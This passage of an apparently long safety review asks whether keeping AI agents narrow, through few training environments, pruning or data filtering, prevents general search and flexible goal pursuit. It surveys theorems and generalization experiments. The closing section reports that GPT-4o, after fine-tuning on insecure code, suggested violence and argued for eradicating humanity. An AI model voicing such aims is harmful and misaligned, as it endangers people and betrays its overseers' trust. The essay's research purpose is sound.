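The model does not include any preference for compact policies, which is why Hubinger and colleagues' single-maze example is a problem for premise 2. If the maze has 1,000 junctions with two ways to turn at each, a list of the correct turns takes up to 1,000 bits. A program that explores a route, backs out of dead ends and tries again stays the same length however large the maze is, so in a big enough maze it is shorter than the list. A strong preference for short programs could then produce general search even though $N$ is 1.

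The strength of this pressure depends on the network and the training method. It is strongest in a process that looks for the shortest program and weakest in a lookup table, which learns each answer separately and can never become an optimizer. Neural networks lie somewhere between. A small network may lack room for the list and have to find something more compact, while a network with billions of adjustable numbers can easily memorize 1,000 turns. But large networks can also represent more kinds of algorithm, including search, so making the network bigger doesn't reliably prevent search.

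Size limits are only one source of pressure towards simplicity. Developers may add a penalty on large or numerous connections, and neural networks tend to fit simple functions even without one. Hubinger and colleagues expect almost every training process to have some bias towards simplicity. They expect a penalty on running time to work against search, because it favours systems that have their answers ready. Memory that lasts from one step to the next favours search, because the system can save intermediate results and continue working on them.

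Training must also be able to reach the search procedure. Most training methods improve a network through small changes, each of which has to help, or at least do little harm. A half-finished search procedure may be useless, in which case training can miss this compact solution and keep improving the list of turns. This is the same difficulty as the 400 bits that search requires up front.

Evolution changes DNA, which then has to specify a whole brain, and Hubinger and colleagues argue that this bottleneck favours compact designs. Deep learning avoids the bottleneck by adjusting the network's connections directly. If the argument is right, the animal evidence may overstate how readily general abilities emerge from narrow training.

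Developers could therefore make learned search less likely by using a network with ample room to memorize, limiting its computation at run time and giving it no memory between steps. But the last two measures would rule out many tasks that need long chains of reasoning. Learned search might also be only modestly general, as in the maze solver, which can handle new mazes but cannot run a shop.

Hubinger and colleagues describe another way a system could learn to search, which depends little on the number of tasks. People often choose actions by working out which will achieve their aims, so a system that predicts people may have to represent that process. It could then use the same process to choose its own actions. An agent trained only to negotiate the price of one product might learn search this way, because its opponents plan and bluff. By this argument, a developer should consider who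 is in the environment as well as how varied it is.

### When stored responses run out

The amount a system can memorize also affects whether it needs a world model, meaning internal information from which one could predict what different actions would lead to. Suppose a system stores good responses to $M$ situations, spread as evenly as possible over everything it might meet. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and adapts the response. This works up to some distance $g(r)$, beyond which an adapted response no longer secures a fraction $r$ of the value that the best action would. Let $\bar d$ be the average distance from a new situation to the nearest stored one. Stored responses typically fall short when

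$$\bar d > g(r).$$

Training then favours a system that works out what situation it is in and derives an action from that. Restricting the environment or enlarging the memory reduces $\bar d$, while demanding better performance reduces $g(r)$. A developer who keeps the environment narrow but insists on near-perfect results could therefore still create pressure for a world model.

Nobody can yet calculate these distances for a realistic environment. The measure would have to count two situations as close when the same action suits both, even if they look nothing alike. The argument also supports only the conclusion that a system learns a world model. The system might then use a fixed calculation to get from its model to a suitable action, without searching through alternatives.

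### What competence implies about world models

Some theorems start with an agent that already performs well and establish what it must have learned, whatever its design or training. They measure performance by regret, the gap between the agent's results and the best possible ones.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that cope with changes in their environment. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. More generally, they proved that if an agent makes optimal decisions under a large enough set of changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causes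 and effects that matter to its objective. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is slightly inaccurate.

The proof uses the point at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose there is a lottery between two changes to the environment, one favouring decision A and the other decision B. As the odds shift from the first change to the second, the best decision switches from A to B. At the switching point, the two decisions have equal expected value, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. For almost every possible environment, enough of these equations determine the whole causal model.

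The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every relevant variable in the environment, which is a strong requirement. It also applies only where the agent's decision does not affect the outcome by changing the environment, so it covers a diagnosis but not a robot walking across a room. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents that act on their surroundings.

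Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, did prove a result for agents that act, but they varied the goals instead of the environment. Their agent operates under one fixed set of rules, observes everything relevant, and accepts goals that consist of up to $n$ steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. Its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $p$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can then calculate an estimate $\hat p$ that satisfies

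$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method is to give the agent an either-or goal. Suppose the action is pulling a lever that opens a door 30 percent of the time. The agent must pull it many times and choose in advance whether to aim for at most $k$ openings or more than $k$. A competent agent picks the likelier alternative, so its choice switches as $k$ rises, and the switching point shows roughly how often the lever works. If the agent achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible success rate, the formula guarantees an error below 0.22 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101. Even at 50 percent of the best rate, the bound for 101 steps is only 0.09. Even an unreliable agent must therefore have learned a lot about its environment if it does better than chance on very long goals.

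Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in small, randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions. Even so, the average error in the recovered model fell at about the rate expected from the theorem as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The rules never change in the 2025 theorem, so a developer counting environments would count only one, but an agent that can pursue many long goals there must have learned its rules. The proof needs only a small family of simple goals. Richens and colleagues suggest that training on such a family could, in principle, give a system enough knowledge to pursue any other goal in the same environment. Task restriction therefore has to limit the variety and length of goals even where the rules stay fixed.

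Later work has removed some of the restrictive conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they cannot fully observe. It also reduced the number of goals the agent must master. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) required low regret only on average over a set of test goals, so an agent can do badly on some of them.

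Nayebi's results also cover memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but a bet on heads wins 80 percent of the time after the first and a bet on tails wins 80 percent of the time after the second. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories must bet the same way after both, so its average regret is at least 37.5 percent. An agent with lower regret must remember something about what happened earlier. If the right bet were the same after both histories, the agent could forget the difference without increasing its regret.

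### One goal in one setting

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an agent's behaviour reveals when it has only a single objective. Their environment has $n$ states and $m$ possible actions in each, and the observer starts with no idea how actions lead from one state to another. Learning which fixed policy is optimal then gives the observer exactly

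$$n \log_2 m$$

bits of information about the environment. The amount is the same for any reward that distinguishes at least two states, whether the agent cares about the near future or the long run.

In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment requires 1,900 independent probabilities. Harwood and colleagues describe the agent as having a partial world model, but recording one of five actions for each of the 20 states takes the same 46 bits. The result is therefore also compatible with a lookup table of fixed responses that can't predict anything.

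Richens and colleagues proved something similar for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Even if such an agent is optimal for every goal of this kind, its behaviour cannot be used to put useful bounds on the environment's probabilities. An agent can know that the left lever works better than the right one without knowing how often either works. Nayebi concludes more generally that competence forces an agent to make only the distinctions that its tasks test.

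These results support premise 1 because they show that a system with one goal in one setting can succeed without a general world model. They support premise 2 much less, since training might still produce a world model that the task does not require. The theorems also cover only what information an agent contains, and Richens and colleagues state that an agent may contain a world model without using it to plan. Some safety proposals would build systems that predict but never act, which would have detailed world models and no goals.

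### How many environments lead to general intelligence

Training might never find a general agent, even in an environment where one would earn the highest score. AI researchers have named two views of how often this happens. The *easy paths* hypothesis says that many environments reward general intelligence and offer a fairly direct route to it through the small improvements that training makes. Under the *hard paths* hypothesis, such environments are rare, and training in any other environment gets stuck at narrow skills, even if that environment is a complex collection of separate tasks.

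The history of game-playing AI supports the hard paths hypothesis. Researchers once thought that mastering chess would take general intelligence, but training and programming for chess, Go and StarCraft produced systems that could do little else. Human evolution is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems. Nobody designed the ancestral environment to produce general intelligence, but only creatures with general intelligence can ask which environments produce it, so they will always find that their own was suitable, however rare suitable ones are. One way to avoid this selection bias is to imagine giving other species as many neurons as humans have, with no extra weight or energy use, and letting their brains evolve for a hundred million years. Supporters of the hypothesis expect that few would ever do science, perhaps because most lack hands that can use tools or a social life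 in which language is useful.

The main objection is based on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It was trained only to predict text, yet it showed a wide range of abilities. Even people who took the idea of hard paths seriously accepted this as evidence against it, although some doubted that predicting text would ever teach a model to reason. Later general-purpose language models have strengthened the objection, although developers also trained many of them in other ways.

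GPT-3 is less of a problem for premise 1 than it appears. Predicting text is one task with a fixed scoring rule, but continuing a legal contract calls for very different behaviour from continuing a recipe or a computer program. The training was therefore extremely diverse in the behaviour it required. GPT-3 does undermine any version of task restriction that counts tasks and ignores their content.

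Task restriction is most valuable if the truth lies between the two hypotheses. Developers would have little need for it if almost no environment led to general agents, because they could train as broadly as they liked, and it would not help if almost every environment did. The proposal works only if there is a range in which tasks are varied enough for useful work but not varied enough for training to favour general search. Anything that makes search easier to learn shrinks that range.

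## How far agents trained in few environments generalize

If premises 1 and 2 are correct, an agent trained in one environment should get much better there and only slightly better elsewhere, and its ability elsewhere should grow as developers add training environments. Experiments on small language models mostly match these predictions on average, but training in a single environment has sometimes led to large gains or large losses in an unfamiliar one. The experiments also measure completed tasks, which makes it hard to distinguish an agent that pursues goals less flexibly from one that has not learned the commands.

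### Game-playing agents trained from scratch

Early experiments used agents with no pretraining, so everything the agents could do came from their training environments. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI introduced CoinRun, a platform game whose levels are generated by a program. They trained agents on a fixed set of levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on their training levels, and a gap remained even at 16,000. Other researchers later used a variant of CoinRun to show that agents can learn the wrong goal.

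OpenAI followed CoinRun with Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they performed as well on unseen levels as on the training levels. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain point also improved performance on the training levels. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model does not predict this, because in it more instances always leave less optimization for each one. Skills learned on some levels apparently helped agents learn others. But success on new levels of the same game falls short of agentic generalization.

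DeepMind went much further in 2021 with XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates the landscape and the rules of the games. Its agents trained on about 3.4 million different tasks. They earned at least some reward on every test task that a human could complete, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that they had never played. When they did not know what to do, they often experimented until they reached a state that satisfied the goal. In 2023, DeepMind trained agents that could remember earlier attempts at a task. Without further training, these agents worked out unfamiliar tasks within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did. These results show that extremely diverse training can produce something close to flexible goal-directed control, but they are weaker evidence about what narrow training would fail to produce.

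### One training environment and four unfamiliar ones

Language models already have many abilities before anyone trains them as agents, so the question for them is how much they gain in other environments from training in one. Xi and colleagues, whose WebShop results appeared earlier, give the most complete answer. Besides WebShop, they used SearchQA (the search engine), TextCraft (the crafting game), ALFWorld (the simulated household) and BabyAI (the grid world). They trained a separate copy of each model in each environment, using reinforcement learning, and then tested every copy in all five. On each turn, the agent wrote out some reasoning and an action, and the environment replied in text.

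The 3-billion-parameter model gained an average of about 51 points in the environment it trained in, and the 7-billion-parameter model gained about 41. In unfamiliar environments, they gained an average of only 3.32 and 3.44 points, respectively. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores, with the training environment in bold.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
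|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

Results varied widely around these averages. Across both models, scores rose in 28 of the 40 combinations of a training environment and an unfamiliar test environment. The largest rise was 18.5 points, for the 7-billion-parameter model trained in SearchQA and tested on shopping tasks in WebShop. Before this training, the model tended to paste the customer's whole request into the shop's search bar, which returned many irrelevant products, and it struggled to find the important details in the long result pages. In SearchQA, it learned to write focused queries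 and pick out relevant information, which helped it in WebShop.

Xi and colleagues attribute this transfer to the similarity between the two environments, since both involve searching. But training in WebShop raised the same model's SearchQA score by only 2.1 points. A developer therefore cannot predict transfer from similarity alone. Transfer also depends on which skills each environment teaches and whether the agent lacks them.

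The largest loss came from training in BabyAI, which lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the available actions at every step. According to Xi and colleagues, the agent came to depend on this list, got worse at reasoning over long sequences of steps, and failed to produce valid actions where there was no list.

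This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The same agent's scores rose by 5.6 points on TextCraft and 1.6 points on ALFWorld, which do not list the available actions either. The 3-billion-parameter model also trained with BabyAI's list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, although its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. The effect of BabyAI training depends on the model as well as the environments.

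Some environments were also harder to transfer to than others. Training in almost any environment improved performance in TextCraft and BabyAI, which require little background knowledge. Transfer was much weaker to SearchQA and ALFWorld, which apply strict rules to the agent's output and give it little feedback. ALFWorld, for example, responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens", so an agent that understands the task but uses the wrong wording gets no help correcting itself.

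The training method also affects transfer, so the same environment can produce a narrower or a broader agent. Liu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning was crucial for preserving a model's performance in unfamiliar environments, even when it did not help in the training environment. Training the model on chosen examples before reinforcement learning helped it keep old abilities but hurt generalization to domains the examples left out.

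### Adding a second environment

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment and then in another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. Averaged over the pairs, the model scored about 3.8 points higher than it originally had in the three environments it had not trained in, compared with 3.4 points higher after training in one. If diversity steadily increased generalization, the second environment should have added noticeably more than this.

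The choice of environments made a much bigger difference. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised scores in the remaining three environments by an average of 15.1 points, while training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered them by 4.9. Order also mattered. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, but one trained in the opposite order scored 25.0. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it a good introduction to SearchQA, which gives very little feedback.

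These experiments also show that the damage from BabyAI is partly reversible. When the damaged agent then trained in SearchQA, its WebShop score recovered to 33.7, higher than before any of this training. An agent that had already trained in WebShop kept its WebShop score of about 86 after training in BabyAI. A poor score after narrow training therefore does not mean that the agent has permanently lost an ability.

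Agents trained in one environment and then another generally kept what they had learned in the first. A model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft, for example, scored 86.3 on WebShop and 82.5 on TextCraft, about as well as models trained on only one of them. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as training on a mixture of them. To keep a system narrow, developers therefore have to limit the environments across its whole training history, not only within each round.

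### Adding many environments

Two environments may be too few for diversity to have much effect. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) compared training sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, keeping the rest of the training setup identical. They tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 held-out environments. All four models, which had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, did better on the held-out environments with each larger training set. Each environment could generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of problems does not explain why the models trained in a single environment did worse.

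This is strong evidence that variety improves generalization, but the skills that generalized were mostly reasoning skills. In a typical *RLVE* environment, the model sorts a list of numbers, solves a Sudoku or finds an integral, and the environment then checks its answer. The model does not have to act on a changing world, so these tests are only indirect evidence about agentic generalization.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a model on a single kind of problem, such as sorting, and varied the difficulty. Under one scheme, problems got harder as the model improved, while under the others the range of difficulty stayed fixed. The model that faced increasing difficulty did better in the 50 held-out environments. When the fixed range had a low upper limit, the model eventually solved every problem and stopped learning. A developer who practises task restriction could therefore cap the difficulty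 at the level the job requires.

Adding environments usually also adds training data, so it is hard to tell which of the two caused an improvement. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two training sets of 20,000 problems each. One contained only program-writing problems. The other was divided equally among writing programs, predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a test fail. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the mixed set did significantly better on mathematics problems, which neither set contained. On programming problems, it did slightly worse with one attempt and better with ten. Variety therefore helped even without extra data, though this experiment too tested reasoning more than acting.

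Two other projects automatically generated software environments, such as simulated shops and booking systems, in which agents use tools to look up and change records. Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) built 191 of them for *EnvScaler*. In one test, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on recorded examples of a larger model's behaviour in these environments, and varied the number of environments. Performance on separate tests of tool use improved most steeply over the first 20 environments and more slowly after that. But the training sets with fewer environments were subsets of the full collection, so they probably contained fewer examples too.

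Song and colleagues also compared training on the half of their environments most similar to the test environments with training on the least similar half. Both clearly improved the model, by similar amounts. This is a problem for task restriction, because it suggests that agents can learn general habits of tool use from environments quite unlike those where they will be used. However, they measured similarity using descriptions of each environment's topic and tools, and environments with different topics can still call for much the same behaviour.

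Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ENVFACTORY*, trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters in 50, 75 or 85 generated environments. Performance on a test of extended tool use rose with each increase in the number of environments. They report diminishing returns, because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would have been smaller even if every environment had contributed equally.

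Xu and colleagues' comparison with other projects is better evidence that the number of environments poorly predicts generalization. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 29.2 across four benchmarks before this training. Training in 85 of their environments raised its average to 33.4, while another project's model, trained in 526 environments, averaged 28.7. The projects also differed in their training methods and the quality of their examples. The model trained in 85 environments got worse at telephone customer support, however, where its score fell from 21.9 to 13.2.

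Training in too many environments can also hurt performance. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) reports experiments on agents that work with images as well as text. Each environment contributed 256 training examples, so adding environments did not reduce the practice in each one. Success in unfamiliar environments peaked at 36.4 percent with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6 percent with 160. Success under familiar conditions also fell, from a peak of 66.3 percent with 40 environments to 42.1 percent with 160. The agents trained in 160 environments apparently failed to learn much of what they were taught, so a developer could not use this decline to get a competent but narrow agent.

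### Environments, tasks and repeated practice

The most detailed measurements come from He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They separately varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each combination of the two. They converted the success rate $p$ into a loss, $L=-\log p$, which is zero when the agent always succeeds, and fitted the curve

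$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty.$$

Here $D$ is the quantity being varied, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however large $D$ became. $K$ sets the size of the removable loss, and $\alpha$ measures how quickly that loss shrinks as $D$ grows. For a model with 8 billion parameters solving mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, $\alpha$ was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore cuts the removable loss by about 25 percent, compared with 16 percent for tasks and 7 percent for attempts.

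Suppose that an agent succeeds half the time and could reach at most 90 percent by increasing the number of environments, tasks or attempts alone. Doubling the environments would raise its success rate to about 58 percent, doubling the tasks to 55 percent and doubling the attempts to 52 percent. Environments helped most and attempts least in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and subject that He and colleagues tested. When they varied environments or tasks, they kept total practice nearly constant, so the benefit of environments did not come from extra training.

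They then examined which kinds of difference between environments matter. Changing only the content, such as giving the agent a new bug to fix in the same software project, had almost no effect, with an $\alpha$ of 0.07. Changing the structure, such as the tools or how the environment responds to them, gave 0.28. Moving to a different world, such as another software project or app, gave 0.44. This supports defining diversity by the behaviour an environment requires, since a new bug in a familiar project probably requires less new behaviour than a new project does. It also shows that a simple count of environments can mislead, since the study's 128 software-engineering environments came from only 11 projects.

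He and colleagues also found that when there were few environments, adding tasks produced almost no improvement on held-out problems. If this holds generally, a developer could train a system on many tasks in a few environments without making it much more general. But they measured this only on mathematics problems. In Xi and colleagues' web shop, training on easy tasks greatly improved performance on hard ones, so practice in one environment can carry over to new tasks there.

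Researchers can also train an agent directly to adapt. *Connect the Dots* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on sequences of tasks where lessons from one task can help with the next. Stephens found that learning is beneficial under roughly these conditions. The model improved on longer sequences and harder versions of its training environments, and to some degree in domains left out of training. A developer who wants to avoid flexible control should therefore be wary of long sequences of related tasks, even in a few environments.

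### What a held-out score measures

All these experiments measure how often an agent succeeds. To succeed in a new environment, an agent has to understand the commands, know relevant facts, keep track of what has happened and keep working towards the goal when something goes wrong. Only the last two are closely related to flexible goal-directed control. An agent could fail in ALFWorld because it writes "grab the mug" when the only valid command is "take mug", even if it would have pursued the chore persistently and intelligently.

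Narrow training removes some of the danger if it makes an agent worse at pursuing goals. But if the agent is just unfamiliar with the commands, a user could restore much of its competence with a list of valid actions or a little practice, and the restriction would have done very little for safety.

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, show how much the harness can matter. A harness is the software between a model and its environment, which gives the model instructions and tools and controls what it sees and remembers. They created three versions of each of five harness components, which can be combined in 243 ways. They trained some agents with a single harness and others with 18, on the same collection of tasks, then tested both groups with 18 combinations that neither had used.

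On tasks similar to those in training, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 18.1 before training, 37.3 after training with one harness and 52.8 after training with 18. Both trained agents had practised the same kinds of task. Some of the 15.5-point advantage came from familiarity, since the agent trained with 18 harnesses had seen every component of the test harnesses before, though not in the same combinations. In Claude Code, a commercial harness made by Anthropic that was new to both agents, the advantage shrank to 6.4 points. A 30-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, with an advantage of 10.5 points on the new combinations and 3.6 in Claude Code.

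These differences are as large as or larger than the average gain of about 3.4 points that Xi and colleagues found in unfamiliar environments. The figures come from different benchmarks and are only loosely comparable, but unfamiliar commands could plausibly account for much of the weak transfer between Xi and colleagues' environments. Their analysis of failures, which used another language model to classify the agents' mistakes, gives some evidence that commands are not the whole explanation. In WebShop, self-contradiction and forgetting earlier steps accounted for 21.9 percent of errors by agents trained elsewhere, compared with 4.3 percent for agents trained in WebShop. Losing track of a task is closer to weak goal pursuit than typing the wrong command is, although WebShop's long and unfamiliar pages may have caused both.

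Better performance in a new environment can also be misleading. Training may have taught the agent to write actions in the required format or to stop when a task is finished, which would raise its score nearly everywhere without making it any better at planning. Similarities between benchmarks make such gains more likely. Xi and colleagues' environments all use short text exchanges with an explicit instruction at the start, and the test environments for *EnvScaler* and *ENVFACTORY* rely on the same kind of tool calls as the training environments. In He and colleagues' web-browsing experiments, the test tasks were new but used the same websites as training. The loose use of "environment" that Barber and Denain warned about also makes studies harder to compare. For example, *SPADE* (2026) refers to one project's 3,255 computer-terminal tasks as training environments.

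Another limitation is that most of the models are small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The largest model in the harness experiments has 30 billion. Sancaktar and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, but only to test the effect of extra data. Among the smaller models, size had little effect on generalization from one environment, since Xi and colleagues' two models made almost the same average gain in unfamiliar environments. He and colleagues found that $\alpha$ for environments rose slightly with size, from 0.38 at 4 billion parameters to 0.43 at 14 billion, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Larger models might get more from each environment, or they might already have the general skills that small models are still learning, and extrapolating from models this small can't rule out either possibility.

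### Separating weak agency from unfamiliarity

A better experiment would vary the interface and the underlying world independently. Researchers could start with three copies of the same model. They would train one in a simulated household and another in many environments, with the same total amount of practice, and leave the last copy alone. They would then test all three in four settings:

| | Household commands | New commands |
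|---|---|---|
| **Household** | the narrow agent's training environment | tests familiarity with the interface |
| **Warehouse with invented rules** | tests adaptation to a new world | tests both together |

The invented rules would prevent the models from relying on facts learned in pretraining. Before each test with new commands, every copy would get the same short practice using them to follow instructions such as "open the second drawer", with no larger goal. The researchers would also ask each model questions about the warehouse's rules to check whether a failure came from not understanding them.

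The tests would also need to disrupt the agent's progress. Once the agent had found an object it needed, the researchers could move the object to another room, lock the usual door or undo a step the agent had already completed. An agent that had learned a fixed routine would tend to repeat it or stop, while an agent with flexible control would find another way to reach the same outcome. Comparing each agent's success with and without the disruption would measure goal pursuit more directly than its overall score does.

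If the narrowly trained copy caught up with the broadly trained one after practising the commands, and recovered from disruptions just as often, then narrow training would have left it unfamiliar with new settings without weakening its agency. If it still recovered less often in the warehouse while using commands it knew and rules it could explain, that would be good evidence for premise 2. Comparing it with the untrained copy would show whether narrow training had weakened an existing ability or just failed to add to it. Bai and colleagues have carried out part of this experiment by changing the interface while keeping the tasks and environment the same, but they did not test a familiar interface in an unfamiliar environment or measure recovery from disruption.

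## Whether a capable model can be made narrow

Developers could satisfy premise 3 either by training a capable model on narrow data from the start or by narrowing a broad one. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark studied both approaches in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025). They observe that general models are now the most competent systems in any given domain, and that developers who want a specialist usually fine-tune a general model. This could be for convenience, since one general model serves many purposes, but it could also be because some narrow skills are hard to learn without broad training.

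### Learning a narrow skill from narrow data

To test this possibility, Michaud and colleagues invented a task based on parity. The parity of a string of ones and zeros is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. In their task, each input consists of control bits and task bits. Each control bit has its own set of task bits, and the network has to give the parity of all the task bits whose control bit is switched on. Suppose the task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 0, control bit A covers the first three, and control bit B covers the last three:

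| Control bits on | Task bits that count | Number of ones | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 0 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 0 1 1 0 0 | 3 | 1 |

The last row is a composite task. A network that can already solve A and B can solve the composite by checking whether the two answers differ.

The network has to learn from examples which bits matter. The main experiment used 64 task bits and four control bits. Each control bit covered four task bits, so the composite answer depended on 16 of the 64. Partial progress doesn't improve accuracy on parity, because a network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than chance. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

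Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on an equal mixture of the four simple subtasks and the composite. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of them learned the composite task, typically needing no more than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion examples. The mixture probably helped because the networks computed the four simple parities in their first layer and combined them in the second. Networks with only one hidden layer learned much more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded.

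This is a problem for task restriction, although the "broad" training here consisted of four parts of the same job. A developer who knew that a job depended on four simpler skills could teach those skills and still end up with a narrow system. This is harder when nobody knows which skills a job depends on, or when those skills are themselves general. For example, drafting a good contract may require some understanding of why people break promises. Pretraining on a huge range of text supplies such skills without anyone having to identify them, and Michaud and colleagues suggest this may be part of why general models do so well at narrow tasks.

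They also describe their task as fairly contrived and say it is unclear whether real tasks show such strong effects. In many domains, it works to train only on data from that domain. Self-driving cars, for example, do not need to learn from a broad collection of text as language models do.

### Cutting down a broad model

If each skill occupied its own neurons, a developer could make a general model narrow by pruning it, which means deleting the neurons the job doesn't use. Michaud and colleagues tried this on small networks that had learned two separate families of parity tasks. They deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family, then briefly retrained the network on that family to repair the damage. Even when they deleted as many neurons as they could, brief retraining could often restore some of the network's ability on the other family too. The two skills shared neurons, and how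 much they shared depended on the network's random starting point.

They got better results by first training the network on the wanted family with an added penalty,

$$R(\theta)=\sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}.$$

Each group $g$ contains the connections of one neuron, and $\theta_i$ is the strength of a connection. The penalty pushes all of a neuron's connections towards zero together, unless the wanted tasks need that neuron. After this treatment, the researchers could delete more neurons. Retraining no longer brought back the unwanted family, regardless of how many neurons they had deleted, so a general model did become narrow in these toy networks.

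The evidence from language models is less encouraging. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to specialize it in predicting Python code. Its predictions got much worse at first but recovered after a little more training on Python. Pruning an existing model took less data than training a Python model of the same size from scratch or training a small model to imitate a larger one. However, after retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python. The model apparently had no separate set of Python neurons to keep.

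Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python, so the models may have kept many of their other abilities. A developer who just wants a cheaper model can ignore this possibility, but whether other abilities remain is the main question for task restriction. Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for narrow models depend on what makes current models general. If generality comes from a large collection of specialized mechanisms, developers should be able to extract the ones they want. If it comes from a single general algorithm, a narrow model that performs as well as a general one may be much harder to build.

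### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

Other researchers try to prevent a broad model from learning particular things. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological weapons. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The strictest version of the filter discarded all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.

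The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subject, but O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on relevant text. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, generally failed within several hundred steps.

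Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. It scored close to chance on multiple-choice medical questions, while its scores in biology and other subjects did not noticeably fall. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is promising for its use on much larger ones.

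Both experiments removed knowledge of a subject, and text about a subject is fairly easy to recognize. Text that teaches flexible goal-directed control is harder to recognize because it has no distinctive vocabulary. People make plans, meet obstacles and try something else in novels, repair manuals, court records and forum posts, and a filter that removed all of this would leave very little. Even a small amount of remaining text might teach the ability. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from occasional phrases in English documents.

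The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues treat this as a security weakness that calls for other safeguards. It also means that a model can lack knowledge of a subject and still work with whatever information it is given, which is the flexibility that task restriction is meant to prevent. Filtering could support the proposal by keeping a model ignorant of matters outside its job, but it has not yet produced a model whose behavior is narrow.

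### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

The easiest way to specialize a general model is to fine-tune it on one job and hope that nothing else about it changes. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, it suggested violence as a quick way to make money and argued for eradicating humanity.

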